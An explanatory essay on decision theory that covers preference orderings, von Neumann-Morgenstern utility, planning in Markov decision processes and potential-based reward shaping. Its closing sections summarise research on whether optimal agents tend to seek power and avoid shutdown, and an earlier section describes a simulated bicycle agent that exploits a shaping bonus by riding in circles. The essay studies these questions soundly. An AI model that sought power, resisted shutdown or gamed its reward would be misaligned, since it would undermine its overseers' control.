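# What a preference ordering over world states implies about how an agent behaves

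## Preference orderings, utility and a single choice

A preference ordering is an agent's ranking of alternatives from best to worst, by its own standards. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, and the alternatives may be anything it can compare, from desserts to possible futures. Economists base their models of consumers on such rankings. Computer scientists who design goal-directed programs usually start with something similar, a rule that gives each situation a numerical score. Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its standard view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, is that an agent's beliefs and desires together determine what it chooses. A ranking of world states covers only the agent's desires.

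Suppose an agent ranks C above A and A above B, where each letter stands for a way the world could be. If someone offers it all three and nothing happens afterwards, it will take C. The ranking alone determines little else about its behavior. It doesn't determine whether the agent would give up A for a coin flip between C and B, because that depends on how much better C is than A compared with how much worse B is. It also doesn't determine whether the agent would move from A down to B in the hope of reaching C later, which depends on which moves are possible and how far ahead the agent looks.

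### States and rankings

A world state describes how the world is at one moment, and it must include everything the agent's preferences depend on at that moment. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on economic models of choice, illustrates this with drinks. Its author has no general preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", because his preference depends on the hour, the weather and the food. He can rank them at 7 a.m. with cereal, or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. If the descriptions left out these details, his preferences would seem to flip from morning to afternoon even though his tastes hadn't changed.

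The same rule applies to the diagrams in which people often draw preferences, with an arrow from the worse state to the better one. In the online essay *a confusion about preference orderings*, the two states an arrow connects always determine its direction. The agent's route and time of arrival cannot matter unless the states include them. An agent that cares about the route is ranking histories, which are complete sequences of states and actions.

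In his 1954 theory, the statistician Leonard Savage used "state" differently, to mean a feature of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as whether it will rain. In his theory, A, B and C would be outcomes.

The basic relation is weak preference, which holds when the agent finds X at least as good as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y but not Y at least as good as X. If the relation holds in both directions, the agent is indifferent between them. A preference ordering must be complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any two alternatives X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as X, or both. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.

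Three states form three pairs, so without ties there are eight possible patterns of strict preference. Six of them are rankings, and the other two are loops, which transitivity excludes. Actual preferences may contain loops or leave some pairs unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences points out that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need a complete ranking. Someone picking one object out of five has to find the best one but can leave the other four unranked.

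### Numbers that record an order

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative so that a preferred alternative gets a higher number. Jill, a character in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, makes one by writing her alternatives on a sheet of lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Every alternative has a place on the sheet because her preferences are complete, and none needs two places because they are transitive. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is an ordinal utility function. For a finite set of alternatives, a preference relation has an ordinal utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive.

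For the agent with the three states, one suitable numbering is u(B) = 0, u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 3. Another is 0, 2.5 and 3, and a third is −40, 7 and a million. Any relabelling that keeps the numbers in the same order carries the same information, because the numbers represent only the order. The relative sizes of the steps between states therefore have no meaning. The step from A to C is twice as big as the step from B to A in the first numbering, but a fifth as big in the second.

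Modern economists use "utility" to mean a position in a ranking, not pleasure or usefulness. The word comes from the utilitarians, some of whom meant a sensation with an intensity and a duration. Jill takes a banana over an apple because she prefers it, and the banana's higher utility only records that preference.

Infinite sets of alternatives need a further condition, continuity, which rules out certain sudden jumps in the ranking. In the chapter's example of a violation, Helen is choosing among cars that vary smoothly in fuel efficiency and acceleration. She ranks them by efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but no real-valued numbering fits it because each level of efficiency would need its own separate stretch of the number line. There are more levels than there can be stretches, a problem that cannot arise with three states.

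### What "it will take C" assumes

Even the easy prediction that the agent takes C from a menu of all three requires more than the ranking. *a confusion about preference orderings* explains that an arrow from A to C lets us predict that the agent will move from A to C when the move is available, there is no other move the agent likes even better, and the situation is a single step with no later decisions. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses the term "choice determination" for the assumption that agents choose a top-ranked alternative from those they believe to be available. This assumption, also called utility maximization, links preference to action. It is an addition to completeness and transitivity, and economists often leave it unstated.

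To predict a choice from an agent's preference ordering, we also need to know what the agent believes about its options. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead in the tomb and takes poison. He ranked eloping with her far above dying, and it was still possible, but he did not know that. Someone who knew his ranking and his actual options, but not his beliefs, would have predicted the wrong act. Beliefs also matter when an agent knows its options but not where they lead. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes King Charles with a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that takes it out. We cannot predict which button he will press from his view of NATO unless we also know what he thinks the buttons do.

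The prediction also assumes that one available option ranks above all the others. Jill likes bananas and pineapples equally, and bread more than either. When bread has run out, her ranking narrows her choice to the two fruits but doesn't determine which one she picks.

The last assumption is that the agent takes the best option. People often break this rule in the everyday sense of "prefer". For example, Bonnie would prefer to go out with her friends, but she stays at home because she promised to babysit. Economists avoid this exception by defining preferences as total, meaning that they already include the pull of promises, habits and duties, so in their terms Bonnie preferred to stay at home. This definition makes the rule nearly true by construction, but it also means that a list of what someone likes is not enough to give a preference ordering. An agent may also have good reason not to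 search for the best option. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people without a ready-made ranking can rationally use shortcuts that save time and thought, although the shortcuts will sometimes lead them to an option they later find inferior.

If all of this holds, an agent making a single choice takes C from the full menu, or A if only A and B are on offer. Neither choice requires numerical utilities.

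### Choosing between gambles

Now suppose the agent has A, and someone offers to swap it for a gamble that yields C with probability p and B otherwise. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh, 2022) uses an even-odds gamble of this kind to show that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the agent's choice. If we know only that the agent prefers C to A and A to B, we can't tell whether it prefers a sure A to the coin flip.

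Averaging the ordinal numbers does not determine whether the agent prefers the coin flip to A. Under the numbering 0, 1, 3, the flip averages 1.5, which is higher than A's 1. Under 0, 2.5, 3, the flip still averages 1.5, but A now has 2.5. Both numberings represent the same ranking, so the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

The way out, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944, is to ask the agent about gambles directly. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Instead of three states, the agent now ranks every lottery over the three states, including the sure things. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, in plain words, are these:

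- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it finds one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good to the agent as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if the agent mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, the order of the two does not change.

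A further technical assumption is that a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries counts as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. This rules out an agent that prefers the compound lottery because it enjoys the suspense of a second draw.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The only changes to u that preserve the agent's preferences among lotteries are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same number to all of them, so u is fixed except for its scale and zero point. Economists call such a function cardinal and usually compare it to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit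 have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit.

We can set u(B) = 0 and u(C) = 3 because the scale and the zero point are free. If the agent is indifferent between A and the gamble when p, the probability of C, is 1/3, then u(A) must equal the gamble's expected utility at that point, 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1. The agent therefore swaps A for the gamble only if 3p > 1, or p > 1/3.

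Another agent might rank the three states the same way but care less about the difference between A and C. With u(A) = 2.5, it accepts the swap only if 3p > 2.5, so its threshold is 5/6. In general, the threshold is the distance in utility from B to A divided by the distance from B to C, or (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(C) − u(B)). Rescaling the utilities or shifting their zero point doesn't change this fraction.

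| Utility function | u(B) | u(A) | u(C) | Swaps A for the gamble if C's probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Same, multiplied by 10 and raised by 5 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 1/3 |
| Same ranking, A closer to C | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 5/6 |

The number u(A) = 1 doesn't explain why the agent refuses a poor gamble, because it is only a record of which gambles the agent refuses. The theorem is useful because one such record predicts many other choices. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of A and B, and another gives a one-in-five chance of C and otherwise B. For the agent in the running example, their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.6, so it picks the second. For the agent with u(A) = 2.5, they are 1.25 and 0.6, so it picks the first. We can predict these choices even if neither agent has faced them before. The ranking of the three states would not be enough,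 because it is the same for both agents.

Utilities do not measure how strongly an agent feels about an outcome in absolute terms. Two agents can have the same utilities, and so make the same choices among these lotteries, even if one is delighted by C and the other considers it only the least bad outcome.

### How far to trust the axioms

These predictions are only as reliable as the axioms. Completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence all have critics, but only the last two are specific to gambles. Continuity implies that an agent who has A will risk B for a chance of C if the probability of C is high enough, though short of certainty. That seems doubtful if B is death and C is only slightly better than A. Many people say that no odds would make them stake their lives for $10. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same people would presumably cross a street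 to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the small chance of being killed. This seems a fairly good defence of continuity as a description of what people do, even if they say otherwise.

Independence is more questionable. In the running example, it requires the threshold to stay at 1/3 if a coin is tossed first and the agent gets B on heads whatever it picks. The French economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate independence, even though the principle sounds hard to deny. One version uses 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. In the first choice, people can take $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing whatever people pick. One option pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, and the other pays nothing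 on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many now choose the option that pays $2,500.

No utility function fits both answers. The first requires that 34 × u($2,400) be greater than 33 × u($2,500) + u($0), and the second requires that it be smaller. The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option. People who answer this way often explain that ending up with nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for sure. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this is a mistake. Either way, no fixed u of the kind the theorem describes can predict both choices of someone who reasons like this.

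The theorem also assumes lotteries with known odds, but outside games of chance, agents mostly have to estimate the odds themselves. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Amy is deciding whether to approach a lost dog. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she can return it to its owner, a 0.3 chance that it runs off and a 0.1 chance that it bites her first. Someone with the same utilities who put the chance of a bite at 0.5 might well keep away. Savage proved that if preferences over a rich enough set of options satisfy a longer list of axioms, they determine both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities that can represent the agent's beliefs. But this requires a great many preferences, including some over options that nobody could choose. In practice, a forecaster who has only the ranking of outcomes needs another source for the agent's beliefs.

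### Terms for decisions that follow one another

Everything so far concerns a single decision with nothing after it. For sequences of decisions, the clearest vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn by trial and error. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans.

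A transition is a move from one state to another as the result of an action. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each state from any given state by each available action. For example, if the robot searches for cans on a low battery, it may return with the battery still low, or it may run out of power and need rescuing. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every possible situation, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

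Reward is the score for a single state or step. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. The value of a state measures what the agent can obtain from it, usually the total reward it can expect from then on under a given policy. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a consequence for each further step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 3 that arrives two steps later counts as 3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 2.43.

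Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are not enough to justify adding up rewards, which also requires a restriction on how the agent ranks histories.

An arrow in a preference diagram corresponds most closely to a difference in reward, since both concern what the agent would like to have if it could get it. The agent's behavior depends on its policy, and a forward-looking policy is based on value. In the running example, B has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value can still be higher than A's if the agent can reach C from B and not from A.

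## Improving step by step and planning ahead

An agent that prefers C to A doesn't necessarily move from A towards C, or improve its state with every move. Its behavior also depends on how it chooses its moves. A one-step improver compares its present state with the states it can reach in one move, goes to the best of them if that would be an improvement, and otherwise stays where it is. Computer scientists call this greedy optimization. A planner instead compares whole courses of action by where they lead.

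A three-state example in *a confusion about preference orderings* shows that having preferences doesn't make an agent a one-step improver. The agent ranks C above A and A above B, as before, and starts in A. It cannot move directly from A to C, but it can move from A to B and from B to C. A one-step improver stays in A forever, because the only state it can move to is B, which is worse. A planner moves to B because it can get from there to C. The two agents have the same ranking and the same options, but they act differently from the first step.

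People often take such detours. Someone with a tolerable job may quit to spend two years as a poor student because a much better job requires the degree. They don't prefer being a poor student to having the tolerable job, and their choice doesn't suggest that they do.

It is a mistake to assume that an agent that prefers A to B will never move from A to B. According to the post, a well-known argument against cyclic preferences contains the same mistake.

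### Two readings of a preference arrow

Once an agent can plan, the author sees two consistent ways to read an arrow from a worse state to a better one. On the first, which we can call the wish reading, an arrow from A to C means that the agent would pick C over A in a single choice with nothing afterwards. We can draw these arrows before we know which moves are possible, but the agent may not follow them. On the second, the plan reading, an arrow shows which way the agent will go after planning. The agent follows these arrows by definition, but we can't draw them until we know all the available moves. In the example, the arrow between A and B points to A on the wish reading and to B on the plan reading.

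The author favors the wish reading, partly because it fits the standard mathematics of sequential decisions, where the modeller first specifies what the agent wants, without asking which states it can reach, and the planning comes afterwards. The wish reading also fits the ordinary meaning of "prefer". Suppose someone thinks of a new scheme with several steps. On the plan reading, their preferences change at that moment, because they now "prefer" each intermediate step to the one before it. This blurs the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. It also mixes facts about the agent with facts about the world. If a direct route from A to C opened up, the arrow between A and B would have to reverse again, even though the agent's tastes had not changed.

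This seems right, though the plan reading has the advantage that anyone who had its arrows could immediately predict the agent's next move. But drawing the arrows requires first predicting all of the agent's behavior.

One commenter on the post objected that if the agent can go from A to B and from B to C, then it can go from A to C, and the diagram should show that. The author replied that the agent might care about delay and so prefer a direct move to a trip through B. Adding an arrow for the whole trip also means comparing courses of action, which a planner does but a one-step improver doesn't. Another commenter argued that if passing through B is a drawback, the agent cares about its route, and the diagram omits that. This objection has some merit, because we can't tell from the ranking C, A, B how much time in B the agent would accept to reach C. A forecaster therefore needs some rule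 for weighing states that come one after another.

### Greedy on value, not on reward

In reinforcement learning terms, the wish reading corresponds to reward and the plan reading corresponds to value, which takes the available moves into account.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in A, 0 for each step in B and 3 for each step in C, and can stay in any state indefinitely. Let its discount factor, γ, be 0.9. Counting rewards from the next step onwards, the value of C is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. The value of B is also 30, because an agent in B can be in C at the next step.

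To find the best move, the planner works out an action value for each option. This is the reward of the next state plus the discounted value of that state:

Q(s → s′) = u(s′) + γV(s′)

V(s), the value of state s, is the largest action value available in s. Computer scientists call this the Bellman equation. In A, moving to B has an action value of 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. Staying one more step and then leaving has an action value of 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. The planner therefore goes to B, and the value of A is 27.

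The planner and the one-step improver both choose greedily, taking the option with the highest score. The planner's scores are action values, which include future rewards, while the one-step improver uses only the reward of each state. In this example, the planner's move from A to B lowers its reward from 1 to 0 but raises its value from 27 to 30. Value need not rise at every step, since an agent that collects a one-off prize may have less left to gain afterward.

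### How patient the agent must be

The planner leaves A only if it gives enough weight to later steps, which here means a discount factor γ above 1/3. Staying in A forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Going through B to C and staying there yields 0 at the first step and 3 at every later one, for a discounted total of 3γ/(1 − γ). This total is larger when 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3.

| Discount factor | Total from staying in A | Total from going through B to C | Best choice |
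|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Stay |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Stay |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Leave |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | Leave |

For other utilities, we can multiply both totals by 1 − γ. Staying is then worth u(A), and the detour is worth (1 − γ)u(B) + γu(C). The agent leaves if

γ > (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(C) − u(B))

This fraction is also the probability of C at which the agent would swap A for a gamble between C and B. The two thresholds agree because the detour puts a weight of γ on C and 1 − γ on B, as does a gamble that gives C with probability γ. The match assumes that the agent adds up discounted rewards and that one utility function covers both risk and delay, whereas a real person might be bold about gambles and impatient about waiting.

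As with gambles, the agent with u(A) = 2.5 has a higher threshold than the one in the running example (5/6 instead of 1/3), although both rank the states the same way. If both have a discount factor of 0.5, the agent with u(A) = 2.5 stays in A and the other leaves. Their ranking, discount factor and available moves are therefore not enough to predict what each will do.

Longer detours require more patience. If the agent has to spend n steps in B before it can enter C, the condition in the running example becomes γⁿ > 1/3. With ten steps in B, the discount factor γ must be above about 0.896.

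A deadline can have a similar effect even on an agent that doesn't discount. With T steps left, staying in A yields T and the detour yields 3(T − 1), so the detour is better when at least two steps remain. For the agent with u(A) = 2.5, it is better only when at least seven remain.

### Adding up improvements

So far the agent has collected a reward for each step it spends in a state. We could instead score each move by how much it changes the agent's utility, so that a move from s to s′ scores u(s′) − u(s). *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses this score in a model fitted to language models' choices in economic games.

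If the agent doesn't discount, the scores along any path from s₀ to s_T add up as follows:

[u(s₁) − u(s₀)] + [u(s₂) − u(s₁)] + … + [u(s_T) − u(s_{T−1})] = u(s_T) − u(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. Each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The move from A to B scores −1 and the move from B to C scores 3, for a total of 2, which equals u(C) − u(A). Because every plan starts in the same state, the plan with the highest total has the best final state. This agent doesn't care how bad the states along the way are or how long it spends in them.

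With a discount factor of 0, only the first change counts. Moving to B scores −1 and staying scores 0, so the agent, now a one-step improver, stays in A. Raising the discount factor from 0 to 1 shifts the agent from considering only the next state to considering only the last.

Between these extremes, the detour scores −1 + 3γ and staying scores 0, which gives the threshold of 1/3 again. Let L be the discounted sum of utilities from the next step onwards. The discounted sum of the changes is L minus (u(s₀) + γL), or (1 − γ)L − u(s₀). If the discount factor is below 1 and the last state lasts forever, a plan with a higher L therefore also has a higher discounted sum of changes, which is why the threshold is the same.

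An agent may also stay in A because it never considered what comes after B. Abels and colleagues model this short-sightedness separately from discounting, with a parameter for the probability that the agent evaluates only the next step. An impatient agent may know that B leads to C but give C too little weight. Telling a short-sighted agent about the route to C might change what it does, but the impatient agent would stay in A.

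### When small steps are enough

The one-step improver gets stuck in A because A is a local peak, meaning that every state it can reach in one move is worse, although A isn't the best state overall. Suppose instead that there are finitely many states, and that every state except the best one has an available move to something better. The improver then keeps moving until it reaches the best state, because each move raises utility and so it can never return to a state it has left. It may not take the quickest route.

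Whether this condition holds depends on the available moves as well as the ranking. Adding a direct move from A to C would remove the local peak without changing the ranking.

Ties cause a related problem. An agent that cares only about reaching the exit of a maze is indifferent between all the other squares. Unless it is next to the exit, a one-step improver has no better square to move to.

One commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* suggested that local peaks may be less of a problem in the real world, because it can change in so many ways that at least one small change is likely to be an improvement. The commenter compared this to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. The conjecture is plausible, but the commenter gives no evidence for it.

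Small steps are also enough if the agent's scores already equal the value of each option, because the planning is then built into the scores. Programmers sometimes try to achieve this through reward shaping, which means giving a learning program extra rewards as hints.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

Careless hints can change which policy is best. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

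In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A move forward then gives a net reward of 2 and a move back gives -1, so every round trip gains 1. Without discounting, the agent gets more total reward by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for a move from s to s′:

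F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now carries an extra penalty of 3. A round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before the programmer added any hints.

Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. When we add up the discounted bonuses along a path, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to 0 as the path gets longer. Every plan from the same starting state therefore gets the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so the order of the plans doesn't change. Without discounting, the first term doesn't shrink, so the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches the same final state and that this state has a potential of 0.

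The ideal potential is the value function. Using the values for a discount factor of 0.9 (27 for A and 30 for both B and C), the reward for staying in A becomes 1 + 0.9 × 27 − 27 = −1.7. The reward for moving from A to B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 30 − 27 = 0, and the reward for moving from B to C is also 0. An agent that looks only at the reward for its next move would now take the detour, which the planner would take with or without the bonus.

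But anyone who knows the value function has already solved the planning problem, so in practice the potential is a rough guess at value. One of the test problems in the slides is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance or on subgoals could reduce learning time substantially.

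The form of the bonus matters even when the underlying guess is good. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewarding a program for its current score with rewarding it for improving that score. A program that earns points at every step for being near the goal may do best to linger there. It gains nothing by lingering if it instead earns points for getting nearer and loses them for moving away.

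Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a program that receives such bonuses with one that receives none but starts with the potentials built into its estimates of action values. The two make the same updates throughout learning. The bonuses therefore have little to do with what the agent wants, and the potential works as an initial guess about where each state leads, which experience can correct.

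Ng and colleagues also proved that if we know nothing about the transitions, this is the only kind of added reward that is sure to preserve the optimal policies. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, their proof relied on a strong assumption about the transitions, and later researchers proved a similar result with weaker assumptions. In an environment whose transitions we know, other bonuses may also preserve the optimal policies.

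### How much lookahead standard test environments require

The three-state example proves that a one-step improver can fail, but it doesn't show how often. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied a related question in 155 environments based on common tests for learning programs. There were 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a collection of computer-generated games), and 33 small grid worlds. They limited each environment to between 10 and 200 steps and used a program to list every reachable state, so they could calculate the best policy exactly.

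They then scored each action by the average total reward an agent would get if it took that action and moved at random from then on. Choosing the highest-scoring action at every step was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds.

The same method works in the running example. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that moves to B and then acts at random collects 24.5 on average, because it soon reaches C by chance. An agent that stays in A for a step and then acts at random collects 21.9. These estimates are crude, but comparing them is enough to lead the agent through B.

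The scores take distant rewards into account because random play continues to the end of the game, so they don't show that a one-step improver does well in two-thirds of these environments. The researchers also calculated how far ahead an agent would have to look if it ignored every reward beyond that point. In 82% of the environments, this distance was longer than the effective horizon, their measure of the lookahead an agent needs when it uses random play to judge what comes later. The effective horizon is at least 1, so in all of those environments an agent has to look more than one step ahead, and one that considers only immediate rewards can go wrong.

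The effective horizon depends on k, the number of steps for which the agent must try every sequence of actions, and m, the number of random trials it needs after each sequence to tell which is best. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is k + log_A m for the combination of k and m that makes this sum smallest. If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the game. If every good action earns a reward, it is short, even if all the rewards arrive at the end.

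The effective horizon is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. Two popular learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, solved this 50-step version in fewer than 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives an upper limit of about 10²⁵.

The effective horizon also helped predict which environments the algorithms would find hard. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where it was optimal to always pick the action that scored best when followed by random play, but in only 15 of the other 51. Across the environments that PPO solved, estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of training steps PPO needed.

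The results for reward shaping were weaker. The researchers made 77 versions of the grid worlds with potential-based bonuses. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

These environments are not a random sample of decision problems, because the researchers kept only deterministic ones with at most 100 million states. They also tested full-length versions of seven Atari games, for which they couldn't compute the effective horizon. In five of the seven, a simple algorithm that chooses actions greedily by their random-play scores beat PPO, DQN or both.

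In a follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance to the 155 environments by giving each step a 25% probability of repeating the agent's previous action. In more than half of them, one greedy step on random-play scores still achieved at least 95% of the best possible result. Many of the others required looking two to five steps ahead. The researchers also built SQIRL, a learning algorithm that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN could solve, and in none where both failed.

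## How the available transitions shape behaviour

A planner in A takes the detour through B only because it can move from B to C but not directly from A to C. If either fact changes, the agent may act differently, even though its ranking is the same. To isolate the effect of the transition dynamics, we can use an agent that cares only about which state it ends up in, doesn't discount later outcomes, and can plan any number of steps ahead. As before, it starts in A and ranks C above A and A above B.

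### One ranking, four sets of moves

Suppose an agent starts in state A and prefers C to A and A to B. If every move is available, the agent goes straight to C. If the move from A to C is missing, it goes to B first and then to C. If the move from B to C is missing too, it stays in A, the better of the two states it can still reach.

In the fourth case, the agent can try to move from B to C, but it succeeds only with probability p. If it fails, it stays in B permanently. Leaving A therefore means trading A for a gamble between C and B. With the utilities of the running example (0 for B, 1 for A and 3 for C), the agent leaves only if p is above 1/3, the same threshold as before.

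| Available moves | What the agent does in A | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | Goes to C | C |
| All except A to C | Goes to B, then to C | C |
| All except A to C and B to C | Stays | A |
| No move from A to C, and one risky try from B to C | Goes to B if p > 1/3, stays if p < 1/3 | C or B if it goes, A if it stays |

In the first three cases, the ranking is enough to predict the agent's behaviour, because the outcome of each plan is known for sure. The fourth involves a gamble, so we need cardinal utilities. If p is 1/2, the agent in the running example goes, but the agent with u(A) = 2.5, whose threshold is 5/6, stays.

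But some risky moves don't require cardinal utilities. Suppose an agent that fails to reach C can go back from B to A. The worst it can end up with is A, so it will try for C if p is above zero. The same is true if it can try again from B as often as it likes, because it will almost certainly reach C eventually. With n tries, its chance of reaching C is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1, the agent in the running example stays in A if it would get three tries (a 27% chance of success) and leaves if it would get four (34%).

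### When every move is possible and reversible

If an agent can move directly between any two states in either direction, only its top-ranked state affects where it ends up. An agent that ranks C first goes to C whether it ranks A above B or B above A. With ten states, there are more than 3.6 million strict rankings but only ten possible destinations. A patient agent doesn't need direct moves to end up in its top-ranked state, as long as it can reach that state from every other state.

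*A confusion about preference orderings* also uses a world like this to explain the wish reading of preference arrows. An arrow from B to A then means that if every transition were available, an agent in B would move to A or to something it likes even more. Our agent would go from B to C, so we would never see it choose between A and B. Its ranking of A and B matters when C is out of reach, or when trying to reach C might leave it somewhere worse.

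Reversible moves also make the agent's starting point less important. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this for agents that discount future rewards in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Multiplying a state's value by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, gives a weighted average of the agent's future rewards. If the agent can move with certainty from each of two states to the other in one step, their averages differ by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 3 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.03.

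Irreversible moves can be much worse. If an agent could stay in A forever but moves into a version of B that it can't leave, its average drops from 1 to 0, and being more patient doesn't reduce this loss.

### True and believed dynamics

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which transitions are possible. An agent with false beliefs about them will still act on those beliefs, but the result depends on the true transitions. Romeo, for example, kills himself in the tomb because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead and that he can no longer live with her.

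A traveler staying at a hostel would rather be at home, but she would much rather be at the hostel than spend the night at a deserted railway junction. Her timetable lists a night train from the junction to her town, so she takes the last bus to the junction. The timetable is out of date, and the train no longer runs. She ends up in the worst of the three places, although her ranking was sensible and she planned correctly from what she believed. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A traveler who hasn't heard about a new train will stay at the hostel and may never learn that she could have gone home.

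Let q be the probability that the agent assigns to getting from B to C, and let p be the true probability. The agent in the running example leaves A if q is above 1/3, but the true expected utility of leaving is 3p. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.1, the agent gives up a utility of 1 for an expected utility of 0.3. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.4, it is badly overconfident but still makes the right move. We need q to predict the agent's first move, and we also need p to predict where it will end up.

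An agent that knows it may be mistaken can sometimes check before it acts. Suppose the agent thinks the route from B to C is equally likely to be open or closed. If it goes without checking, its expected utility is 1.5. If it can find out before leaving A, it goes when the route is open and stays when it is closed, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a general reason why free information can't make such an agent worse off by its own estimate. The agent can always ignore what it learns, so all its earlier plans remain available.

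### Predicting behavior without knowing the ranking

We can also learn something about an agent's behaviour from the transition dynamics when we don't know its ranking. Suppose a patient agent has to go through one of two one-way doors. The left door leads to B, where the agent must stay. The right door leads to a hall, from which the agent can go to either A or C and must then stay there. The agent goes left only if it ranks B first, which is true in two of the six strict rankings. It goes right in the other four.

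Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind because they wanted to know whether highly intelligent machines would tend to seek power and avoid being shut down. They take a set of rewards and consider every way of redistributing them among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favor going right over going left if, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many redistributions favor right as favor left.

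The proof pairs each reward function that favors left with one that favors right. If B has the highest reward, left is better. Swapping the rewards of A and B gives A the highest reward, so right is better. Two different reward functions can't have the same partner, because swapping back recovers the original, so those that favor left can't outnumber those that favor right. The reward functions that give C the highest reward also favor right, which makes the count four to two in favor of right.

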